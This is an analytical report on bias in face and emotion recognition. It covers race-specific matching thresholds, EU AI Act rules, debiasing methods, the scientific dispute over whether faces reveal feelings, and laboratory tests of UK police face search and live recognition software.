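These conditions suit a one-off test better than a race-specific threshold in daily use. Such a threshold needs race labels for as long as the system runs, whereas Article 4a calls for the organisation to delete them once the correction is done. A remedy applied during training, such as the method in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, fits more easily because it needs group labels only until training ends. The ban on access by other parties could make it harder to hire an outside laboratory. If FairCal works well enough without labels, a company may struggle to show that it strictly needs race data to correct bias, though it could still argue that it needs the data to measure bias.

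Article 4a doesn't replace data protection law. The regulation calls detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest, one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of sensitive data. A separate directive with a similar provision covers the police. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked that such use of sensitive data remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict necessity test but applies it to far more organisations than before.

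The EU is also debating a change to the GDPR itself. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the change would permit sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets, whereas Article 4a covers using such data deliberately to reduce bias. The member states agreed their position on the package that includes this change in October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

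For now, European law does more to permit companies to look for bias than to require it. Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category, and the same regulation postponed that duty for providers of high-risk systems. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gives the new date for most uses on the high-risk list as 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

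### Is a different threshold for each race discrimination?

Suppose two travellers at a border gate each score 0.50 against their own passport photographs. Under the separate thresholds in the invented example, the gate opens for the traveller from group A but not for the one from group B, although they differ only in the race on file. Many people would call that discrimination, whatever the purpose. Salvador and colleagues accept that rules against discrimination might forbid using racial labels this way.

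Race-specific thresholds may be unlawful even when they are meant to correct bias. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race or sex, though that ban doesn't cover border gates. European law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of their race, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Race-specific thresholds could count as direct discrimination, while a single threshold that gives one group nine times as many false matches could count as indirect discrimination. Article 4a permits the use of race data to correct bias, but it doesn't make every correction lawful.

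Defenders of separate thresholds can reply that the two travellers' scores are the same number but much weaker evidence of a match in group B. In the example, a score of 0.50 in group A is about 109 times as likely for two photographs of the same person as for photographs of two strangers, but in group B it is only 12 times as likely. Requiring a higher score in group B therefore holds both groups to the same standard of evidence.

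This is a good argument, but it doesn't justify the whole adjustment. A match at A's threshold of 0.47 is about 18 times as likely to come from the same person as from strangers. For B, the ratio is the same at about 0.51. At a threshold of 0.53 it is about 62, so B is held to a stricter standard than A. If the same ratio were required for both groups, B would still have more than twice as many false matches as A. Anyone who wants equal false match rates needs a further reason, such as the view that people should face the same risk of someone else passing as them.

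The strength of that reason depends on whether the higher threshold protects the people it treats differently. At the border gate, it makes the system turn away 1.2% of group B's honest travellers instead of 0.3%, mostly to keep out impostors. The case for a higher threshold is stronger in a police search, where it keeps innocent people in group B from becoming suspects.

Methods without labels avoid some of the problems of racial classification, because they base the correction on the face itself rather than on someone's opinion of a person's race. Terhörst and colleagues defend their method on the principle that similar individuals should be treated similarly. But embeddings contain a lot of information about race, so a cluster can act as a proxy for a racial group even if nobody has labelled it. Normalisation for each individual is the easiest version to defend, because it measures how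 often that person's own photograph resembles a stranger's, but Linghu and colleagues found that it didn't help at strict thresholds.

Using a single threshold isn't neutral once the operator knows how it affects each group. The operator would have to justify the extra false matches, which is hard if another supplier's model produces far fewer. In NIST's tests, the gap between groups varies so much among leading products that a buyer can often reduce it more by changing models than by adjusting scores, and can run the new model without recording anyone's race.

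## Can emotion recognition be made fair if faces do not reliably show feelings?

Fair emotion recognition could mean that the software labels every group's faces as unprejudiced annotators would, or that it is equally accurate about what people in every group feel. Researchers have made some progress with labels, although many of their tests are small. Accuracy about feelings is much harder to achieve, because the evidence suggests that a face is a weak guide to them.

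*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1976 experiment in which people watched identical reactions from an infant. They tended to call the reaction anger if they thought the infant was a boy and fear if they thought it was a girl. A developer could remove this stereotype by training a model to give the same answer for both, but we still couldn't tell from its answer what the infant felt. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review of the field, describes the output of such systems as a prediction about visible behaviour, not a measurement of an inner state.

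### Reweighting and rare groups

One of the cheapest remedies is to make some training photographs count for more than others. Reweighting can break AffectNet's link between men and anger by giving each photograph the weight

weight = share expected if sex and emotion were unrelated / actual share

About half the people in AffectNet are women, so the expected share of angry faces is about 8.8% for each sex. The actual shares are 4.9% for women and 12.7% for men. Each picture of an angry woman therefore counts 1.8 times, and each picture of an angry man counts 0.7 times. Pictures of happy women count 0.85 times and pictures of happy men 1.2 times. In the earlier example of an ambiguous expression, these weights change the chance of anger from 50% for a man and 21% for a woman to 36% for both.

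*EMO-Debias* (2025) compared 13 methods for reducing differences between men and women in software that infers emotion from voices. Among the methods that use sex labels, reweighting and one other stood out for reducing bias on every measure with little loss of accuracy. Adversarial methods, which try to hide a person's sex from the model, often narrowed one gap and widened another. Voices differ from faces, but reweighting does not depend on anything specific to sound. It may also reduce accuracy less than developers expect, since Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that the biased datasets they created made their face models less accurate as well as less fair.

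Reweighting can't help much when a group is nearly absent, because it only makes the same few photographs count more. In *Mitigating Aging Bias in Facial Expression Recognition through Subgroup-Aware Data Augmentation*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead drew two training sets from AffectNet. One kept the original mix of ages, and the other had 3,000 pictures from each of four age groups plus all 973 pictures of people who appeared to be 85 or older.

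| Apparent age | Accuracy, original mix | Accuracy, balanced mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 67.7% | 66.3% |
| 18–39 | 69.0% | 68.2% |
| 40–64 | 67.4% | 67.1% |
| 65–84 | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| 85 and over | 64.9% | 69.3% |

Balancing seems to improve accuracy slightly for older people and reduce it slightly for the young, but the figures for the oldest group are unreliable. Of the 15,000 pictures in the original mix, about 45 (0.3%) showed people aged 85 or over. Gao and colleagues tested on a fifth of the pictures at a time, which leaves about nine of these faces per test. Accuracy for this group varied between tests with a standard deviation of 14 points, which fell to 2.5 points in the balanced set. They read this drop as a sign of more stable learning, but the larger number of faces could explain it. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points with nine faces and about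 3 points with the balanced set's 195.

They also tried augmentation, which creates altered copies of existing photographs. They rotated, blurred and distorted older people's pictures more strongly than younger people's. The new model recognised sadness and other negative emotions far better than the baseline, which had labelled most faces neutral. But the new model had also trained on different photographs, so the result doesn't show that augmentation caused the improvement. The baseline's test set contained only a few pictures of people over 64, all of them happy or sad.

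The retrained heads that Hallmen and colleagues tested brought larger gains for children, though only within a single collection. Retraining on photographs of a few dozen children was enough to raise accuracy on the two largest collections by 13 to 28 percentage points, with almost no loss on adults. However, untrained adults had validated the children's expressions in the largest collection, so accuracy there was measured against adult judgment.

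### Telling the model about groups, or hiding them

*Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (Xu, White and colleagues, 2020) compared two opposite strategies. The attribute-aware model receives the person's race, sex and age along with the photograph, so it can interpret the same features differently for different groups. The disentangled model is trained to remove that information from the embedding, much as DebFace does in face recognition. The attribute-aware model needs those attributes whenever it is used, whereas the disentangled model needs them only in training.

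They trained both, and an ordinary baseline, on RAF-DB. All three used augmented photographs, which had raised the baseline's average accuracy from 65% to 74% without making it fairer overall. The table gives accuracy averaged across seven expressions, so rare expressions count as much as common ones. The last row is the worst-served group's accuracy divided by the best-served group's.

| Group | Baseline | Attribute-aware | Disentangled |
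|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 73.3% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| White women | 74.7% | 74.9% | 75.5% |
| African American men | 66.4% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| African American women | 87.6% | 75.8% | 74.6% |
| Asian men | 67.8% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Asian women | 65.6% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| Fairness score | 74.8% | 85.3% | 87.7% |

The disentangled model raised the fairness score by 13 points, mostly because accuracy fell for African American women, the best-served group. Accuracy for Asian women, the worst-served group, rose by 3.4 points. If accuracy for African American women had stayed at 87.6%, the fairness score would have risen only to about 79%.

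Even the fall at the top may be due to chance, because the test included only five fearful, six disgusted and ten angry African American faces, men and women together. Each expression makes up a seventh of the average, so a single fearful face could move the African American result by almost three points, and the separate results for men and women by more. Before augmentation, the baseline scored 77.0% for African American men and 61.6% for women, the reverse of the order in the table. Cropping and rotating photographs probably did not reverse a real difference of that size. Xu and colleagues warn that results for the smallest groups are unstable, and *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models* (2025) criticizes many studies for reporting gaps without testing whether chance could explain them.

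The modest gain for Asian faces is more reliable because there were more of them. Both methods improved accuracy for Asian men and women without reducing it for white people.

On a much larger collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was only to tell smiling from not smiling, all the models were about 93% accurate and almost equally fair. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) reports raising fairness between men and women on the same task from 98.3% to 99.1%. Such scores leave little room for improvement, and they are little evidence of how models would do on anger or fear, which are harder to recognise. None of the seven models that Hosseini and colleagues trained recognised even half of the fearful or disgusted faces.

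### Correcting annotators with muscle codes

All these tests treat the annotators' labels as correct, including RAF-DB's, which are biased towards "happy" for women. Chen and Joo found this bias and designed a training method to correct it.

Their method takes photographs three at a time. Two show the same muscle movements, such as raised cheeks and lifted lip corners, and the third shows different ones. If d_same is the squared distance between the embeddings of the matching pair and d_different is the squared distance from one of them to the third photograph, the method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

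penalty = d_same − d_different + α, or zero if that is negative

Suppose α is 0.5, and a smiling man's embedding is at a squared distance of 1.0 from that of a woman with the same smile and 0.8 from that of an unsmiling man. The penalty is then 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.7. Training reduces it by moving the embeddings of the two smiling faces closer together and the unsmiling man's farther away. The model still learns from the annotators' labels, but the penalty makes it less likely to give the two smiles different answers. The developer sets how much weight the penalty has relative to the labels.

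Chen and Joo trained models on web photographs and tested them on laboratory portraits in which equal shares of men and women were happy. The table gives the percentage-point difference between the shares of women and men that each model classified as happy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Gap, ResNet-50 | Gap, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Hiding sex (uniform confusion) | 4.6 | 8.5 |
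| Hiding sex (gradient projection) | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Training the model to tell the sexes apart | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Separate classifiers for men and women | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Muscle codes | 0.6 | 2.8 |

The muscle codes worked best with both networks, although results varied by two or three points between runs. Uniform confusion, the technique behind Xu and colleagues' disentangled model, barely narrowed one gap here and slightly widened the other. A model that can't distinguish men from women may still reproduce a bias through features that differ between them. These results are good evidence that developers need to correct biased labels directly.

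The correction depends on software that detects muscle movements equally well for men and women, which Chen and Joo checked. It also assumes that the same movements should get the same label. That is reasonable if the label describes the face, but it might be wrong if the label is meant to describe a feeling, because men and women could differ in how often they smile without being happy, and the photographs would not show this.

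### Swapping the sex in a description

Language models can infer emotions from a written description of a scene instead of a photograph, which makes it easy to change a person's sex and nothing else. Herbert and colleagues took 1,000 descriptions, made a male and a female version of each, and asked six models to choose from 26 emotions. They defined an unbiased model as one that gives each emotion equally often to both sexes, a form of demographic parity. They chose this definition partly because there is no objective record of how often men and women feel each emotion, which equalised odds would require.

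They conclude that instructions such as "Disregard any gender bias you have" don't meaningfully reduce bias, and that developers need to retrain the model on pairs of descriptions that differ only in the person's sex. But their results show little bias to remove. Of the 155 comparisons they could make between men and women, four were statistically significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about eight. GPT-5 mini had no significant differences. Their test treats the male and female versions as unrelated descriptions, so it could have missed small but consistent differences.

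### Do people scowl when they are angry?

Whether the label given to a face reveals what the person feels is a question for psychology. The most influential review of it is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists who began with different views. They reviewed more than 1,000 studies over about two years. They asked how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion (reliability), how rarely they make it when they don't (specificity), and whether the answers hold across cultures and situations (generalisability).

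People scowl more often when angry than chance would predict, but Barrett put the average at less than 30% of the time. The rest of the time, angry people may smile, cry or show nothing. People also scowl when they concentrate, hear a bad joke or have a stomach ache. The reviewers concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl, as much of the technology tries to do.

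Paul Ekman's followers have a large body of evidence for the opposing view. In 1971 Ekman and Wallace Friesen reported experiments with the Fore people of New Guinea, who had little contact with outsiders. Participants heard a short story, such as one about a friend's arrival, and chose the matching face from a few photographs. About nine in ten adults chose the expected face for happiness, and large majorities did so for most other emotions, though they didn't reliably tell fear from surprise. Later studies in many countries also found agreement well above chance.

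This is evidence that people in different cultures associate certain posed faces with certain emotions. It doesn't show how often people make those faces when they feel the emotions. People can recognize a symbol that doesn't occur in real life, such as the light bulb over a comic character's head that means an idea. Having participants choose from a short list also raises agreement, because they can find the right answer by elimination.

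Studies of spontaneous expressions address the question more directly. David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham (2009) photographed judo athletes just after they won or lost medal matches. Athletes who had been blind from birth moved much the same facial muscles as sighted ones, so they can't have learned those expressions by watching others. This supports an inborn tendency, but such a tendency can still be a poor guide to any one person's feelings. José-Miguel Fernández-Dols and María-Angeles Ruiz-Belda (1995) found that Olympic gold medallists smiled mostly while interacting with other people, although they had good reason to be happy throughout the medal ceremony. This fits the psychologist Alan Fridlund's theory, summarised in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, that expressions are social signals of what people want to convey.

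The largest study is *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues. They used a neural network to label expressions in six million videos from 144 countries, and other software to identify what was happening in each video. Expressions labelled as awe, for example, were more common at firework displays, and those labelled as triumph were more common at sports events. About 70% of the pattern linking expressions to situations was shared across 12 regions of the world.

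This is strong evidence against the idea that expressions vary arbitrarily between cultures. It also answers a fair complaint about Barrett's review, that six stereotyped faces are too narrow a test of how people express emotion. But Cowen and colleagues had no record of what the people in the videos felt. They found that, on average across millions of videos, certain expressions are more common in certain situations. People at a wedding, for example, may smile because guests are expected to. English-speaking raters in India labelled the faces used to train the network, so it applied one group's reading of expressions to videos from around the world.

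The two sides therefore disagree less about the data than they first appear to. Faces contain some information about feelings, and some patterns of expression are widely shared. But software used to judge one worker or pupil from one face needs a much closer link between expression and feeling than either side has demonstrated.

### Equal error rates on a poor measure

Suppose a company films two groups of employees at work, recording 1,000 moments from each group, and that 100 of each group's moments show someone who is angry. Employees in both groups scowl 30% of the time when angry. When not angry, those in group A scowl 5% of the time and those in group B 10%, perhaps because group B's work requires more concentration. The software detects every scowl and labels it "angry", exactly as the annotators would.

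| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors against annotators' labels | 0% | 0% |
| Angry and labelled angry | 30 | 30 |
| Not angry but labelled angry | 45 | 90 |
| Share of "angry" labels that are right | 40% | 25% |
| Share of angry moments missed | 70% | 70% |

Most of the people the software labels angry are not angry, and it makes this mistake twice as often for group B as for group A, yet the usual tests rate it as perfectly accurate and fair. The developer can't discover the problem by using more photographs or better annotators, because the error lies in inferring anger from a scowl.

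Now suppose that group B also scowls only 5% of the time when not angry. Judged against people's real feelings, the software then satisfies equalised odds and equal precision. But 60% of its anger labels are still false, and it still misses 70% of the angry moments. A coin toss would also satisfy equalised odds. Equal error rates show only that each group faces the same risk of a mistake, and someone who loses a promotion because of a false label is still harmed.

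A scowl still carries information in this example, because it raises the chance that someone in group A is angry from 10% to 40%. That could be useful for comparing one large audience's average reactions to two advertisements, if the link between faces and feelings is about the same for both advertisements. Comparing two groups of people is riskier, because a difference in how often they scowl would look like a difference in how often they are angry.

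To correct bias in how the software judges feelings, a researcher would need independent evidence of what people felt, probably from their own reports at the time. Such reports are imperfect and expensive to collect, and anyone who has them may not need to analyze faces.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw emotion inference from Azure Face, its face analysis service. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. The company also withdrew software that guessed sex, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. Rhue had found that two products, one of them an earlier version of Microsoft's emotion software, rated Black and white basketball players differently.

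Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, gave three reasons: experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, inferences might not carry over between uses, regions and demographic groups, and the technology raised privacy concerns. Only the second is about bias in the ordinary sense, and the first would still be a problem even if every group had the same error rate.

Microsoft kept the option of using these features in tools for people with disabilities, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. This can make sense even if the software can't detect feelings, because a blind user may only want to know what a sighted person would see. For that purpose, an unprejudiced annotator's label is the right answer.

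### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. The ban covers both selling and using such systems for these purposes, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble cites limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues examined. It adds that the systems could lead to discrimination, and that employers and schools have power over the people they watch.

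The ban has limits, some of which the European Commission explained in guidelines published that month:

- It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and ways of moving. Software that looks for anger in the text of an email falls outside it.
- It makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. The Commission reads this narrowly, so an employer can't rely on it to monitor stress or burnout in general.
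- Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions under the Act, so a system may warn a lorry driver who is falling asleep.
- A call centre may not track its employees' emotions, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers'.

The medical and safety exception is hard to defend on scientific grounds alone. If a scowl is poor evidence of anger in an office, it is no better in a hospital, and a mistake there may do more harm. A clinic can combine the software's output with other evidence, and medical devices must meet separate rules, but neither makes inferring emotion from a face more reliable.

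The regulation of July 2026 did not postpone this ban. But where emotion recognition remains legal, for instance in shops, the Act classes it as high-risk, so most of the duties to test and document it were delayed until December 2027. Since August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have generally had to tell the people exposed to it.

The Act also distinguishes between an expression and an emotion. Software counts as emotion recognition if it infers from a smile that someone is happy, but not if it reports only the smile. A supplier could therefore stop labelling smiles as happiness and still sell the software to employers, who could draw the same unreliable conclusion themselves.

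## What happened when British police tried to correct a biased system?

In 2024 British police chiefs raised the threshold on their main face search system to reduce false matches, which were much more common for Black and Asian people than for White people. They lowered it a month later because searches were producing too few leads. The Home Office has chosen replacement software that did far better in the same laboratory test, but it is unclear whether police have switched to it.

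### A test with 401 volunteers

Police forces across the UK run face searches on the Police National Database. An officer submits a probe image, such as a still from a security camera, and the software returns the custody photographs that look most like it. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test this software, which is made by Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test.

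The 401 volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets. Nearly all belonged to one of six groups, which ranged from 45 Asian men to 86 White men. "Asian" here mostly means people with roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh. The test database held about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 for each group.

The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database. It ran another 3,914 with the volunteer's photograph left out, so any match the software returned was wrong.

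With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it would also return a list of strangers whenever the person wasn't in the database, so the laboratory tried several thresholds. The table gives the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for searches where the person wasn't in the database and the true positive identification rate (TPIR) for searches where they were. For the TPIR here, a search counts as correct if the right person was among the top two results.

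| | Threshold 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPIR, White people | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FPIR, Asian people | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| FPIR, Black people | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FPIR, Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| FPIR, Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TPIR, White people | 99.7% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| TPIR, Asian people | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
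| TPIR, Black people | 99.8% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| TPIR, Black women | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| TPIR, Black men | 99.9% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, Black people had about 140 times as many false positives as White people. That ratio is very imprecise because the standard error of the White figure is as large as the figure itself, as it would be if all the White false positives came from a single volunteer. One more such volunteer would have roughly halved the ratio. There is still clearly a gap, since chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 1,000 tests.

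At 0.70, the ratio falls to about four, but false matches increase for both groups. Half of all searches for a Black person who is not in the database return someone else, compared with about one in nine for a White person.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminates the false positives, but the software then misses 13% of the Black people who are in the database, 9% of the White people and 2% of the Asian people. Black women have by far the most false positives at 0.80, while Black men have the most missed matches at 0.90.

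A false positive can make an innocent person a suspect, while a missed match mostly harms the investigation. So a police force worried mainly about wrongful suspicion would have good reason to accept a gap in missed matches to remove the gap in false positives.

It might not have to accept much of either. At 0.85, the software found about 97% of both Black and White people, and only 0.2% of searches for absent people returned a stranger. The remaining differences in false positives were too small for the laboratory to distinguish from chance. But the volunteers' photographs were clear and mostly well posed, and the laboratory warns that scores change with image quality. The best threshold for blurry stills could be quite different.

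### Whose faces come up

A false positive in this kind of search directly affects someone in the database, not the unknown person in the probe image. The two look alike and are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. The laboratory therefore also worked out who would appear as the top result when the person being searched for wasn't in the database.

In one version of this calculation, the laboratory assumed that police search for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. The first column below comes from the arrest figures the laboratory used, and the second shows its results at a threshold of 0.70.

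| Group | Share of searches | Share of false top results |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. In one sense this is true, because White men make up 29% of the false top results in the table but only 4% when searches are spread evenly across the six groups. But the mix of searches doesn't explain the whole disparity, since Black women account for about 1% of the searches and 9% of the false results.

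Some of that disproportion comes from the test database, which held as many Black women as White men. A real police database would probably hold far fewer Black women, so the software would have fewer chances to pick one wrongly.

A threshold also makes the results less equal but better for everybody. With the same mix of searches, Black people make up 14% of the false top results with no threshold and 25% at 0.70. But with no threshold, every search for an absent person returns a stranger, so 1,000 such searches return 1,000 strangers, about 140 of them Black. At 0.70, only about 130 of those searches return a stranger, and about 33 of the strangers are Black. The threshold therefore spares most of the Black people who would otherwise have come up, though the shares alone would suggest that it had harmed them.

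### The threshold goes up and comes down

Police chiefs knew about the bias well before the public did. In December 2025 the Guardian, citing internal police documents, reported that the chiefs had raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month after making it.

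The fall from 56% to 14% did not necessarily mean that detectives lost many useful leads, because a "possible match" can be the wrong person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold to 0.90 lost only about 8% of genuine matches. If that was also true of the photographs police were searching with, and their new threshold was no higher than 0.90, then the 14% of searches that still produced a match imply that at most about 15% had been finding the right person before the change. Nearly all of the lost leads would then have pointed to the wrong person.

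That is the most favourable case for the higher threshold. Real probe images are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs, and a poor picture of the right person gets a low score, so forces probably lost some genuine leads as well. The two percentages can't show how many. To find out, the chiefs could have sampled the searches that no longer returned anyone and checked how many had previously led to the right person. They would then have known how many correct identifications they lost for each innocent person spared.

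The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was also unaware of the chiefs' decision at the time. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, that the ICO had heard of the bias only the week before. She called this "disappointing" because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

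The official response did not restore the higher threshold. According to the government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of the manual safeguards. The government said it was confident that these safeguards protected the public from the bias, and asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to check.

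Meanwhile, police were searching more. Earlier in 2025 the inspectorate itself had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to require officers to search the available databases before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Forces had run more than 250,000 searches in 2024. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by a company that sells face comparison software, cites an inspectorate figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, with 74% returning at least one possible match.

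If that figure is right, the share of searches that returned a possible match was higher than the 56% recorded before the chiefs raised the threshold. This suggests that police had not restored the stricter setting, although the two figures may not count the same kinds of search.

### Replacing the software

The Home Office also had the option of buying a better algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested software from the French company Idemia using the same volunteers, photographs and database size.

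Idemia's software uses a different scale. When the right person was in the database, they always scored at least 3,981. When they weren't, no stranger scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores, such as 3,500, therefore gave perfect results for every group, and the laboratory judged the software equitable at those settings.

The system could have a substantial false match rate despite its perfect score, because the test included only 60 Black women and 45 Asian men. If 5% of all Black women had a close enough lookalike in the database to cause a false match, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 60 did. For the 45 Asian men, the rate could be more than 6% with the same chance of finding no false matches. The laboratory ran several searches for each volunteer, but pictures of the same person tend to resemble the same strangers, so the extra searches add less information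 than searches for new volunteers would.

There is more to go on than the absence of errors, though. The laboratory also reported how often strangers reached lower thresholds:

| Idemia threshold | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, White women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 10.0% | 15.6% | 7.9% |
| 2010 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| 2212 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| 2343 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The overall false positive rate halves with roughly every 145 points added to the threshold. If that trend continued, a threshold of 3,500 would give about one false positive in 25,000 searches. For Black women, whose rate falls a little more slowly, the same calculation gives about one in 8,000. Extending the trend this far is risky, but it correctly predicts that roughly one stranger in the whole test would score as high as 3,051. So the true rates are probably far below 5%, though they may not be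 equal.

They would also be higher in a larger database, roughly in proportion to its size.

The most convincing evidence for Idemia's software comes from settings at which it did make mistakes. The next table compares the two products at thresholds where their overall false positive rates were similar.

| | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2212 |
|---|---|---|
| FPIR, everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| FPIR, White people | 0.04% | 1.5% |
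| FPIR, Asian people | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| FPIR, Black people | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| FPIR, Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| TPIR, everyone | 99.0% | 100.0% |

Black people had 1.6 times as many false positives as White people with Idemia's software, a difference that could be due to chance, and more than 100 times as many with Cognitec's. Both were tested on the same volunteers and photographs, so the software must account for most of the difference between these ratios. White people had more false positives with Idemia's software than with Cognitec's at this setting, but an operator could remove them by raising the threshold a long way, without losing any genuine matches in the test.

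Poor photographs could bring the problem back. If stills from security cameras score well below 3,500 even when they show the right person, forces will again be short of leads and tempted to lower the threshold. The false positives return below 3,052. Black women had the highest false positive rate at three of the four lower settings in the laboratory's table and tied for the highest at the fourth. At 7,727, which is above the safe range, the software found 95% of Black men but only 90% of Black women.

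Three-quarters of the volunteers were 42 or younger, so they can't have included many elderly Black women either. In NIST's 2024 figures, an Idemia algorithm had a false match rate of about 1 in 69 for West African women over 65. The version the Home Office chose may be better, but this test could hardly have shown whether it had the same weakness.

The laboratory wrote in October 2025 that a new Home Office service, Strategic Facial Matching, would use the Idemia software. It is unclear whether police searches have since moved to it. The inspectorate was still reporting a biased algorithm in November 2026, which suggests that the old software remained in use at least until the inspection.

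### Essex and the cameras that found more Black people

Police also use live face recognition, in which cameras on a street compare passers-by with a watchlist. Essex Police paused its use of these cameras after a University of Cambridge field study found an unexpected bias. The system correctly identified Black participants on the watchlist more often than other participants on it.

In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory published *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, a test of software from Corsight, the company that supplied Essex. The laboratory replayed video from five police operations held in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The same pool of volunteers had walked past the cameras, usually about ten times each, among tens of thousands of members of the public.

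The table shows its results with a watchlist of about 180,000 photographs. Police use much smaller watchlists, but one this large produces enough false alerts to study.

| Group | TPIR at threshold 55 | FPIR at threshold 55 | FPIR at threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 94% | 0.20% | 0.59% |
| Black women | 88% | 0.83% | 2.67% |
| Asian men | 92% | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Asian women | 89% | 0% | 0% |
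| White men | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| White women | 89% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 55, which some police operations have used, the system found Black men most often and White men least often. The Cambridge result was in the same direction. The laboratory nevertheless reported no statistically significant difference between the groups and judged the software equitable at that setting.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. The laboratory tested all six groups together, and differences of this size would arise by chance about 15% of the time. But judging from the laboratory's figures, the gap between Black and White men is about three times its standard error. That is hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for it being the widest of 15 possible comparisons.

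Part of the difference between groups may come from the location rather than the faces. The system found 93% of people on the watchlist on the day at Piccadilly Circus when more Black volunteers attended, but only 84% on one day in Oxford Street. The laboratory says this contributed to the differences between groups, so its test can neither confirm the Essex result nor rule it out.

Better recognition is an advantage on a phone, but it makes people on a police watchlist more likely to be stopped. If 1,000 wanted Black men and 1,000 wanted White men walked past cameras with the laboratory's hit rates, about 60 of the Black men and 140 of the White men would be missed. Two people wanted for the same offence would face different odds of arrest because of their race. Equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates, treats that as unfair whichever group has the higher rate.

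The better way to close the gap in hit rates is to improve the rate for everyone else, rather than lower it for Black men. If the people found belong on the watchlist, the system has made no mistake about them, and lowering the rate would only let more wanted people go. Watchlists can also include missing people, who benefit from being found. None of this makes the gap fair in the meantime, particularly if Black people are already overrepresented on the list.

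False alerts are the more serious problem for bystanders, and the laboratory's results on them are less reassuring than its conclusion. At threshold 55, the system produced only seven false alerts, involving three people. Based on the percentages, one Black woman appears to have set off about five of them, on roughly half her walks past the cameras. The risk therefore varies within a group, and someone who resembles a person on the watchlist may set off the system repeatedly.

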